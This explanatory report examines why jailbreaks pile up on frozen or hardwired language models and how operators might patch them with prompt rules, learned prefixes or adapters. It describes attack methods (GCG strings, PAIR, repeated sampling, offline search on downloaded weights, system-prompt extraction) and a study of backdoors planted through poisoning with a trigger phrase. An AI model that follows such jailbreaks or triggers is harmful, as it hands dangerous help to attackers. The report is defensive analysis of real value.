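The first half of that argument looks weaker now, because OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 by November 2026. The second half has more support, since OpenAI probably would not have kept the August 2024 version of GPT-4o running for so long if nobody used it. A program that sorts customer emails or fills in forms may not need a better model for years, and its owner may value knowing exactly how the current one behaves.

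Taalas argues that a chip is cheap to replace when its model becomes outdated. Paresh Kharya, its vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs a hundred times as much as having chips made for it in reasonable volumes. A developer that has just spent a billion dollars on training would need to spend only another ten million on chips. The comparison is less relevant to a customer who downloads Llama for free and would have to weigh the cost of the chips against the cost of renting ordinary processors.

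Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) objects that a hardwired chip "starts aging the day it works". If a better model comes out every six months, two months of manufacturing take up a third of the time before the next one. *AI baked into silicon* therefore expects the technology to suit consumer products and basic administrative work in public services rather than the most advanced uses. A consumer company might even welcome the ageing, since an outdated model gives people a reason to buy a new device.

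Flaws complicate this calculation. A customer who rents a model can leave it when a serious jailbreak appears, losing little but the work of switching. A customer who has bought a hundred thousand chips would have to write them off to do the same, and so has a strong financial reason to keep the flawed model running with a prompt fix, an adapter or a filter.

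## Why a published jailbreak keeps working on unchanged weights

A jailbreak that works on a frozen model today should work about as often in three years, because the weights will not have changed. New jailbreaks therefore add to the old ones, whereas the provider of a hosted model can respond to a published jailbreak, and attackers then have to look for another.

Because models pick their tokens partly at random, the same jailbreak can fail on one attempt and work on the next. An attacker can therefore keep sending the same text. If the attempts are independent, a jailbreak with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore tests repeated, unchanged requests as well as single attempts. For two of the three small models tested, the researchers left the temperature at 0.8, their software's default, rather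 than raising it to provoke failures.

An attack's success rate carries over only to the same weights used in the same way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not always reproduce the originally published success rates, partly because the models and test settings differed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran each against the model and settings of its original paper. It rebuilt eight of them from the original paper's text alone, so a written description can be enough to reproduce an attack.

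### Counting open flaws

Suppose people discover *r* jailbreaks in a model each month, and the provider fixes each one after an average of *m* months. The unfixed jailbreaks at any moment are roughly those discovered in the last *m* months, so their number settles near *r* × *m*, a result known in queueing theory as Little's law. If the provider fixes none, the number keeps growing, reaching *r* × *t* after *t* months.

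As an example with invented figures, if people discover two jailbreaks a month and each takes a month to fix, about two work at any time. Without any fixes, 72 would work after three years.

The maintained model in this example still has flaws. If discoveries come at random, a model with an average of two open jailbreaks has at least one open about 86% of the time. To have none open 90% of the time, the provider would need to fix each one in less than two days. Regular repair helps mainly by making jailbreaks go out of date, so an attacker needs a recent one instead of one published three years ago, which would still work on the frozen model.

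### Shared causes and slower discovery

The figure of 72 includes every jailbreak as a separate flaw, but many exploit the same weakness. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed systems. Nineteen disguise the request and the answer with a cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role-play. If all the ciphers exploited a single weakness, the 28 jailbreaks would have at most ten causes. The researchers chose their jailbreaks for variety, so the same proportion may not hold elsewhere, but 72 published jailbreaks could plausibly have far fewer causes.

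A developer who can repair the cause of a jailbreak gets rid of a whole family of jailbreaks at once. The owner of a frozen model can't make that repair, so attackers can keep producing variants of the same trick with little effort.

Discovery may also slow, since people tend to find the easiest flaws first and then move on to newer models. Suppose a model has only 40 jailbreaks to find, and each undiscovered one has a 5% chance of being found in any month. Discovery starts at two a month, as before, but the total found after *t* months is about 40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/20)). The table compares this with the earlier example.

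| Time since release | Open if each is fixed after a month | Open if never fixed, with steady discovery | Open if never fixed, with only 40 to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 24 | 18 |
| 2 years | 2 | 48 | 28 |
| 3 years | 2 | 72 | 33 |

These figures are also illustrative. Slower discovery halves the three-year total, but the number of open flaws never falls over time. In the last column, nearly every flaw there is to find is open by the end.

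Nobody knows how large the pool is for a real model, and interest in an old model can last. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was already two years old, and two versions of Llama 2, from 2023. Researchers like to test new attacks on models that earlier papers used so that they can compare results. As a result, new attacks keep appearing for models that nobody is updating.

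### One attack for many copies

If thousands of companies run the same weights, an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and use it against all of them. In *Locking it down*, an article for the security company Sophos, Vörös compares this to an attack on passwords. Websites normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. An attacker can compute a table of hashes for millions of likely passwords in advance, then look up stolen hashes in it. The same table works against every site that hashes passwords in the same way. The standard defence, called salting, adds a different random value to each password before hashing it, which makes the prepared table useless.

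Sophos's researchers developed a similar defence, "LLM salting", which changes how a model refuses. It builds on work by Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusals to a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Researchers find this pattern, called the refusal direction, by averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. When the activations for a request line up with this direction, the model tends to refuse.

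The GCG attack in the Sophos study adds a machine-generated string of tokens to a harmful request. The string shifts the model's activations away from the refusal direction, so that the request looks more like a harmless one. To salt a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on a mixture of 90% ordinary conversations and 10% harmful requests. They trained it to answer normally and refuse when it should, but penalised it whenever its activations on a harmful request lined up with the old refusal direction in layers 16 to 20. The model therefore learned to refuse using a different internal pattern. A string prepared for the original model targets a pattern that the salted model no longer relies on.

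The researchers tested salting on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, using 300 GCG attacks per model, all of which had worked on the original version. On Llama 2, roughly 40% to 60% of the attacks still worked after ordinary fine-tuning or a change of system prompt. After salting, 2.75% worked on Llama 2 and 1.35% on Vicuna. Neither model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, changed by more than the usual variation between runs.

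The effect is large, but the test conditions were favourable, with only a single type of attack and all attacks fixed in advance. GCG strings are tuned to one set of weights, so they may be easier to disrupt than a role-play that works through its meaning. An attacker who obtains a salted copy could also prepare new strings for it. Vörös reports results only for attacks carried from the original model to a salted one. A vendor with a thousand customers would also want to know whether an attack made for one salted copy works on another, which is the situation password salting protects against.

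Salting only works on weights that can be rewritten. A company running its own copy of Llama could do it, but the owner of an HC1 could not, because the chip's weights are in its wiring. An adapter might produce a similar shift on the chip, though somebody would have to test that.

### Searching on a private copy

Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and on a hosted model the provider can see them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accounts that reach certain risk thresholds go to further review, and OpenAI may then restrict or ban them. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying without the provider seeing any of the attempts.

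Having the weights also allows more kinds of search. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* uses three attacks that need different levels of access, and anyone with the weights can use all of them. In the first, a second language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and tries again, which requires only a chat window. The second uses the probabilities that the target assigns to each token, which show whether an attempt is getting closer even when the model still refuses. The third assumes full access to the model and evolves a set of human-written jailbreaks over many generations.

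This also applies to the HC1, even though its weights are hard to read off the chip. Its model is a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, so an attacker can search for jailbreaks on the downloadable original. Compression will probably stop some of them from working on the chip. But if it stopped only the same share as ordinary fine-tuning did in the Sophos study, an attacker who started with 300 jailbreaks would still have more than a hundred that worked.

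Developers also search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 processor to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Few attackers could match that search, but an eight-billion-weight model runs on a single graphics card, so a useful search for jailbreaks in it takes far less computing.

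A jailbreak found on a small model may also work on other models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on leading systems. The developer of a leading system can respond when this happens. But if a jailbreak found on a leading system also works on a frozen model, nobody can remove the flaw from the frozen model's weights.

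### How long it takes to break a maintained system

In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, having studied more than 30 leading systems. The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, though some took much longer to find than others. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse. Extracting such answers from another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

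The fortyfold increase is between two different systems, so it measures what developers achieved with better training, extra monitoring and faster repair of reported jailbreaks, not the effect of patching one model. The first system was vulnerable to an attack that was already public. If its owner had frozen it then and added no outside protection, the time would not have risen above ten minutes.

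The increase was also confined to certain areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Breaking recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A summary published with the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

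More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences. A buyer choosing a model to freeze should therefore check how much work went into its safeguards, because a high capability score is weak evidence of good ones.

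More recent tests show a similar spread. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

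Repeated testing of GPT-5.6 also showed no sign that jailbreaks were running out. The Institute attacked the system in several rounds in 2026, and OpenAI improved it in response to each one. The testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours, and they expected to find more. They had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its classifiers.

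OpenAI could at least block the jailbreaks it knew about. With the safeguards around the model switched off, the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search let the model complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

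### Newer attacks on older models

A frozen model faces attacks that did not exist when its developer trained it. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Later versions of Llama refuse more of these attacks, but a product that uses an earlier version does not benefit from that improvement.

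Jailbreaks succeeded less often on some small models than on larger ones because the small models could not follow the attack. Given a jailbreak with many steps, they produced something incoherent or off topic, which the researchers did not count as a success. Llama 3.1 8B may be somewhat safer for this reason, especially if attackers design increasingly elaborate methods for larger models. This is weak protection, though, because attackers can still use a simpler method.

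Attackers and testers can also tune an attack method to models of this age. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the team tried attack settings on three models and kept those that worked best. Two of the three, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, are close to Llama 3.1 8B in size and release date. The team then barred any model used for tuning from being scored on the benchmark. An attacker can tune a method to one particular frozen model in the same way, and the settings will keep working for as long as the model is in use.

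The clearest figures on how new weights handle old attacks come from much larger models. OpenAI collected a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, then ran them without the filters it uses in its live products. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer of 2026, refused 5.8% of those about high-risk biology and 59.0% of those about cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 97.3% and 91.5%.

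The comparison is unfair to the older model, since the attacks were chosen to break models like it, and OpenAI warns that the scores do not reflect ordinary use. But a frozen model does face a growing collection of attacks designed to break it. New weights don't automatically help, either. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, which refused 11.5%. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to new training against jailbreaks, and half of the test attacks came from an attacker model that was not used in that training.

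### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

The accumulation of jailbreaks hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse such a model on their own computer. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals altogether, which makes jailbreaks unnecessary. Accumulation is a greater risk for those who run an unaltered copy for others, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot or a school with a homework assistant. Their users cannot change the weights, so they need a jailbreak to get past the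 refusals. The operator may never hear that one exists, because the developer has no list of everyone who downloaded the model.

These permanent copies are also catching up with closed models in ability. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A jailbreak that unlocks hacking advice is more serious when the model can give better advice.

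### What a defender gains from a fixed target

Defenders can also benefit from a frozen model's permanence. An operator can test every published jailbreak once and keep the results for the life of the model, whereas the developer of a changing model has to repeat the tests. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI re-ran known jailbreaks to check that none had started working again.

Known attacks can also be easy to recognise. Each of the 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* is a template that disguises any request without needing a language model to write the disguised version. The template is easy to reuse, but it also gives the defender a regular pattern to look for. In the earlier illustration, a filter that caught 95% of the 72 open jailbreaks would leave about four, close to the two in the maintained model.

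This argument is weakest for attacks that are not on the list. Attackers reword attacks that stop working, and they may keep their best discoveries secret. OpenAI tested systematic variations of old attacks on Astra and its safeguards, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. But when it searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that elicited help with writing exploits, and had to add defences against them.

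A frozen model's operator can block newly published jailbreaks only by continuing to update a filter. The maker of an offline device has to ship the filter's list of known jailbreaks with the product, and that list will be incomplete as soon as someone publishes another.

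## Correcting odd habits by instruction: OpenAI's goblins and Claude's temporary rules

An instruction in the prompt is often enough to suppress a quirk, because nobody tries to bring the quirk back. OpenAI used one in April 2026, when its new model GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins, and Anthropic has used many for its Claude models. Both companies could treat these instructions as temporary because they expected a new model within months.

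### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both words to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and use of a rare word can nearly triple without many users noticing. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

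Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for one, "Nerdy", described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had added to it. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher.

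OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of goblins rose in answers given with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can change the other.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers were later used for fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to use the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

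### A line in Codex until the next model

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 began mentioning goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. These training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

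Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, says the model must never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* notes that the sentence appears twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had published with Codex's code.

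A prompt fix covers only the product whose prompt contains it. Gizmodo describes chat logs posted by Barron Roth, a Google employee who ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate agent program. At least one of his agents had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently where a person might write "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was one of the reasons for the instruction.

Users can also remove the instruction about goblins. Codex stores its instructions in a text file on the user's computer, and OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts the program with the remaining instructions. The habit can then return, because the model's weights have not changed.

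GPT-5.6 followed in July. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026) that an OpenAI researcher had announced that the problem was fixed and the new model would mention goblins in moderation, where they were cute or appropriate. The fix fits OpenAI's explanation of the cause, although the new model also differs from the old one in many other ways. Codex had needed the line for about ten weeks. GPT-5.5's weights have not changed, so anyone still using that model still needs the line.

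### Temporary rules in Claude's prompts

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, including old versions, so outsiders can see when it adds or removes a rule. Drew Breunig, who compares these prompts on his blog, calls many of the short rules "hot fixes", a programmer's term for quick repairs to software already in use.

Breunig found several temporary rules in the prompt for Claude 3.7 in May 2025. When asked to count letters or words, the model had to number each one before answering. When given a classic puzzle, it had to quote every condition first, in case the user had changed one to trick it. Breunig reports that the prompt for Claude 4, a month later, contained none of these rules. The new model could nevertheless count the R's in "strawberry", which earlier chatbots had got wrong.

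Claude 4's prompt had a new rule against opening an answer by praising the question. Breunig connects the rule to the flattering version of GPT-4o, which had appeared about a month earlier and which OpenAI had first tried to correct by editing the prompt. He thinks Anthropic had no time left to train against the same fault.

| Instruction | In the prompt for | Absent from the prompt for |
|---|---|---|
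| Number each letter or word when counting | Claude 3.7 (May 2025) | Claude 4 (June 2025) |
| Avoid hackneyed imagery in poems | Claude 3.7 (May 2025) | Claude 4 (June 2025) |
| Avoid describing actions between asterisks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Opus 4.7 (April 2026), Fable 5 (June 2026) |

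Anthropic can also add a rule to the prompt of a model it has already released, without retraining it. Willison (2025) records that the prompt for Opus 4.5 included a rule that the model need not apologise to people who were insulting it, and that Anthropic added the same passage to the prompts of the older Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 19 November 2025.

### What a deleted rule proves

Breunig thinks Anthropic almost certainly trained Claude 4 to avoid the faults covered by the old rules. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, similarly supposes that Anthropic dropped the ban on the three words because the new model no longer overused them. Both are inferences from the published text. Claude 4 answered the strawberry question correctly without the rule, which gives Breunig's inference some support, but it is only one question.

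The banned words came back in Fable 5.1, and the rule against them grew from seven words in Opus 4.6 to 34 because Anthropic added an explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous". Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suggests that the habit was either hard to train out or noticed too late. The habit is not limited to Claude. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers customers a line for their own prompts that bans "genuinely" and other stock phrases. A new model may therefore keep the old quirk or acquire it again.

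A company can also drop a rule because it was causing trouble, even if the model itself hasn't improved. The prompt for Fable 5 included instructions never to thank people merely for reaching out and never to encourage them to keep talking. Anthropic removed both instructions in Fable 5.1. Breunig would like to see the data behind this decision. He writes that at best the rules were ending conversations too abruptly, and at worst they were driving users away.

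Some rules disappear from the published system prompt but still apply. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noticed that Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. He asked the model about the tool. Its reply included detailed rules for using it and a statement that they came from a separate block of instructions, which Anthropic does not publish.

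The reason for deleting a line is clearer when the line supplies a fact rather than correcting a habit. The prompt for Opus 4.6 said that Donald Trump was president. Willison explains that without this line the model tended to deny it, because its training data ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Opus 4.7 no longer needed the line because its knowledge was reliable up to January 2026. But new events soon create new gaps, and in August 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a notice in a Claude prompt about Anthropic's suspension of two models that June, after the training data ended.

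### A model with no successor

Breunig describes a cycle in which Anthropic observes a fault, suppresses it with an instruction in the prompt, and then trains the next model to avoid it. The owner of a frozen model can take only the first two steps. If Claude 3.7 had been built into a chip, its operator would still need the rule about counting letters today, and would have had to add others as users discovered more faults.

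The lines that supply facts would need the most work. A model trained in 2024 has no information about 2025, and by 2030 it will be missing several more years. Its operator would have to update old lines as well as add new ones. For example, a sentence naming the president would be wrong once a new president took office.

One advantage of a frozen model is that instructions that work should go on working, so its operator doesn't have to rewrite them to suit new weights. Eric Provencher, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, warns that instructions written for older models can hinder newer ones. Earlier models had to be urged to test their code, for example, but Astra does so unprompted, and the same instruction now leads to needless tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic made the cut to its coding agent's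 prompt because the Fable 5 models worked better with fewer instructions.

### The cost of each added line

The goblin instruction is 25 words long and appears twice in Codex's prompt, for a total of 50 words, or about 70 tokens. The model processes these tokens with every request, including requests from people who would never have seen it mention goblins even without the instruction.

At the July 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 per million input tokens, 70 tokens add $350 to the cost of a million requests. Caching reduces this cost because the provider stores its intermediate results for the opening of the prompt and reuses them when the next request begins the same way. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for reading the stored part, which cuts the $350 to $35, plus a small charge for storing it. Reuse stops at the first token that differs. Willison thinks this is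 why Anthropic puts the current date, which changes daily, near the end of Claude's prompt.

One instruction is therefore cheap. But a frozen model that gained one 25-word rule a month and never lost any would have 36 rules after three years, totalling about 1,250 tokens. Without caching, they would add $6,250 to the cost of a million requests at the same price.

Caching also doesn't free up space in the context window. Claude 4's whole prompt came to about 23,000 tokens, over 11% of the model's window. Fixes make up less than half of a prompt like this, since nearly 80% of the similar prompt for Claude 3.7 dealt with tools such as web search. But the whole prompt would still not fit on the HC1 chip, which could hold roughly 14,000 tokens on a generous estimate. Breunig also cites research from the company Databricks in which many models performed worse as the window filled up.

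Instructions can also have side effects on the answers. Fable 5's prompt told the model to avoid bullet points in most writing but did not explain why. Breunig partly blames this for the model's prose, which he found compressed curt points into dense paragraphs, like a bulleted list without the bullets. Fable 5.1's prompt allows lists more freely. It forbids formatting mainly in friendly or emotional conversations, and explains that formatting would feel too formal there.

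A model may also follow an instruction too literally. Fable 5 was told to make one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with general advice to search as often as the answer requires. Breunig guesses that the earlier model followed the numbers too closely.

Willison saw something similar with an example in Fable 5.1's prompt. In it, a parent asks for a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent exactly the same request and got the same axolotl in almost the same words, though other requests may well produce other animals. Still, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic told an audience that examples tend to "constrain" the newest models, according to The Decoder.

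Long lists of rules are also more likely to contain contradictions. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance can make GPT-6 Astra pause and leave work unfinished, and strongly recommends that customers check every file of instructions the model can read. Even OpenAI's own guide suggests one line telling the model to use lists only when information is "genuinely parallel" and another banning the word "genuinely". That clash is harmless, but the operator of a frozen model may have rules written years apart by people who never met, and deleting one of them could bring back a quirk that nobody remembers.

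### Why instructions work less well against jailbreaks

Users who like goblins can delete the Codex instruction without hurting anyone, but a rule against writing malware would not stop an attacker who could edit the file containing it.

Keeping the prompt on the provider's server stops users from editing it but does not keep it secret. Breunig could study Claude 3.7's full prompt because a user, Ásgeir Thor Johnson, had extracted it from the model. Willison got Opus 4.7 to list its tools and their descriptions just by asking for an exact copy. An attacker who knows a rule's wording can look for a request that it doesn't cover.

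Fable 5.1's rule on song lyrics is about 130 words long because Anthropic expects people to look for loopholes. It forbids reproducing lyrics, then specifically rules out the last lines, the chorus, the tune written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and claims to have written. The model must also refuse reworded versions of a request it has already declined, and must not take the user's word for a song's age, such as a claim that it was published before 1929. A rule against mentioning goblins only has to correct the model's habit, but people who want lyrics can keep looking for an approach that Anthropic left out.

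Attackers can also claim that the operator has withdrawn the rule or that their case is an exception. Nothing in the prompt enforces the operator's authority, so the model has to judge whose text to follow. Training it to obey the operator more firmly helps, but a useful assistant also has to follow its users. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6 that a user's instructions take precedence over those in a skill file, a stored set of directions for a particular kind of task. This is sensible for ordinary work, but it makes a skill file a poor place for a safety rule, because the instructions of an attacker writing as a user would take precedence too.

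In Sophos's tests on Llama 2, about half of the prepared attacks still worked after the system prompt changed, and an attacker who could adapt them to the new prompt would probably have done better. But an operator might write a prompt to counter a particular attack, which the researchers did not do.

Some safety problems are closer to quirks, and a line in the prompt is more promising for these. Anthropic added an instruction to Fable 5.1's prompt not to tell people that self-harm works or helps, even if they say so themselves. Breunig assumes that the company also trains against this, and sees the line as an extra nudge against the model's tendency to please. An instruction is more promising here because a person in distress who says that self-harm helps is not trying to defeat a safeguard, and will not keep rewriting the message to get around the rule.

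## Small trained additions to a frozen model: prefixes and adapters

A prompt fix can only use words, and its writer has to guess which words will work. An operator can instead train a small set of numbers to fix the flaw, without changing the model's weights. These numbers go either in front of the user's text or inside the model's calculations.

### A prompt made of numbers

A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama 2 7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A written prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens. Arif and colleagues put 50 extra lists in front of the user's text and trained every number in them. This prefix has 204,800 numbers, equivalent to 0.003% of the model's 6.7 billion weights.

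The method needs a safer reference model for the old model to imitate. The reference model only has to supply text, so a vendor could use one available only through an API. For the patch against toxic language, the researchers initialized the prefix with the embeddings of a short instruction to be helpful and safe, which worked much better than starting from random numbers.

Training then had two stages. In the first, the reference model answered a set of prompts, and an algorithm adjusted the prefix to make the old model more likely to produce the same answers, token by token. In the second, the researchers paired a safe answer from the reference model with a toxic answer from the old model, and the algorithm adjusted the prefix to favour the safe one. They discarded a pair if the two answers were about equally toxic or if the better one was still too toxic. Used alone, the first stage left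 toxicity close to its original level, while the second reduced it but made the text much less fluent.

Training used 1,079 examples and took about 1.7 hours of GPU time. The file was 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model, so a vendor could plausibly send out a patch within hours of learning about a flaw.

### What the prefix fixed

The researchers compared the prefix with a brief written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", and with the reference model itself.

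| Unwanted output | Model | No patch | Instruction | Prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxic text | Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Gendered wording | Llama 2 7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered wording | Vicuna 13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers | Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
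| Unsafe answers | Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For toxic text, the table gives the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts. For gendered wording, it gives the share of sentences containing a word such as "he" or "she". For unsafe answers, it gives the share of 320 harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

The prefix did much better than the instruction, but a longer, more careful instruction might have narrowed the gap. In a separate experiment with the same Llama 2 model, 43% of prompts still produced toxic text with a toxicity prefix, rather than 12.5%.

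The gender result is weaker than it looks, because Vicuna 13B stopped writing "he" and "she" but still gave male and female words almost as unequal probabilities as before. In examples from the smaller Vicuna 7B, the patched model's answers also stopped reflecting the prompt. Asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes the colour grey, it described someone sociable who enjoys travelling. It gave almost word for word the same description of a friend who likes collecting things. It probably learned this from the reference model, whose answers were nearly as generic.

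The researchers tracked fluency using perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent writing. On the toxicity test, it rose from 8.67 to 10.85 for Llama 2 and from 8.04 to 14.40 for Llama 3. For Vicuna 7B it rose only from 6.80 to 7.40, so perplexity gave little sign that the answers had become generic.

The patch against harmful requests addressed an easier problem than the table suggests. The researchers had first fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions, which made them too likely to comply with harmful ones, and the prefix restored the missing refusals. They measured unsafe answers and perplexity for this patch, but not how often it made the models refuse harmless requests.

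### The jailbreak tests

Arif and colleagues then tried three kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. One used ready-made templates, and another added a string of tokens, as in a simplified GCG attack. The third, called PAIR, had a second language model revise its jailbreak after each reply. All three worked every time on the over-compliant models, with or without the written instruction, but never on the models with the prefix.

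The attackers had little chance to adapt to the patch. PAIR could adjust to the patched model's outputs, but it had only five attempts per request, while its inventors described jailbreaking models in twenty. Arif and colleagues leave open whether the patch would withstand stronger adaptive attacks.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so they were already old when the study appeared in November 2025. Their age matters less for work on frozen models, because several of the models studied are close in size and age to the Llama 3.1 8B in Taalas's HC1.

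The learned prefix did much worse in an outside test on Llama 3.1 8B itself. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the model by poisoning its training data so that a secret phrase, such as "Current year: 2026", would switch off its refusals. They then tried to repair the model with several methods, including the learned prefix. They combined five ways of planting the phrase with four sets of ordinary tasks, making 20 cases. In 17 of them, the phrase still worked on at least 90% of harmful requests after they added the prefix. A backdoor is harder to remove than ordinary bad behaviour, but the result shows that the perfect scores in the original tests do not carry over to every kind of attack.

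### How an adapter works

A prefix influences the model only through its input. An adapter changes the calculation inside the model's layers. Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, a system for running models on Apple's AI hardware, gives the formula for one set of weights:

Y = XW + α(XA)B

X is the list of input numbers, Y is the list of output numbers, and W is the grid of fixed weights. A and B are two much smaller trainable grids, and the constant α scales their effect. If α is zero, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

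Suppose X and Y each have 4,096 numbers, as in many parts of an eight-billion-weight Llama. W then has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At a rank of 16, A and B each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the size of W. They also add about 0.78% to the arithmetic, since the model uses each number in one multiplication per token.

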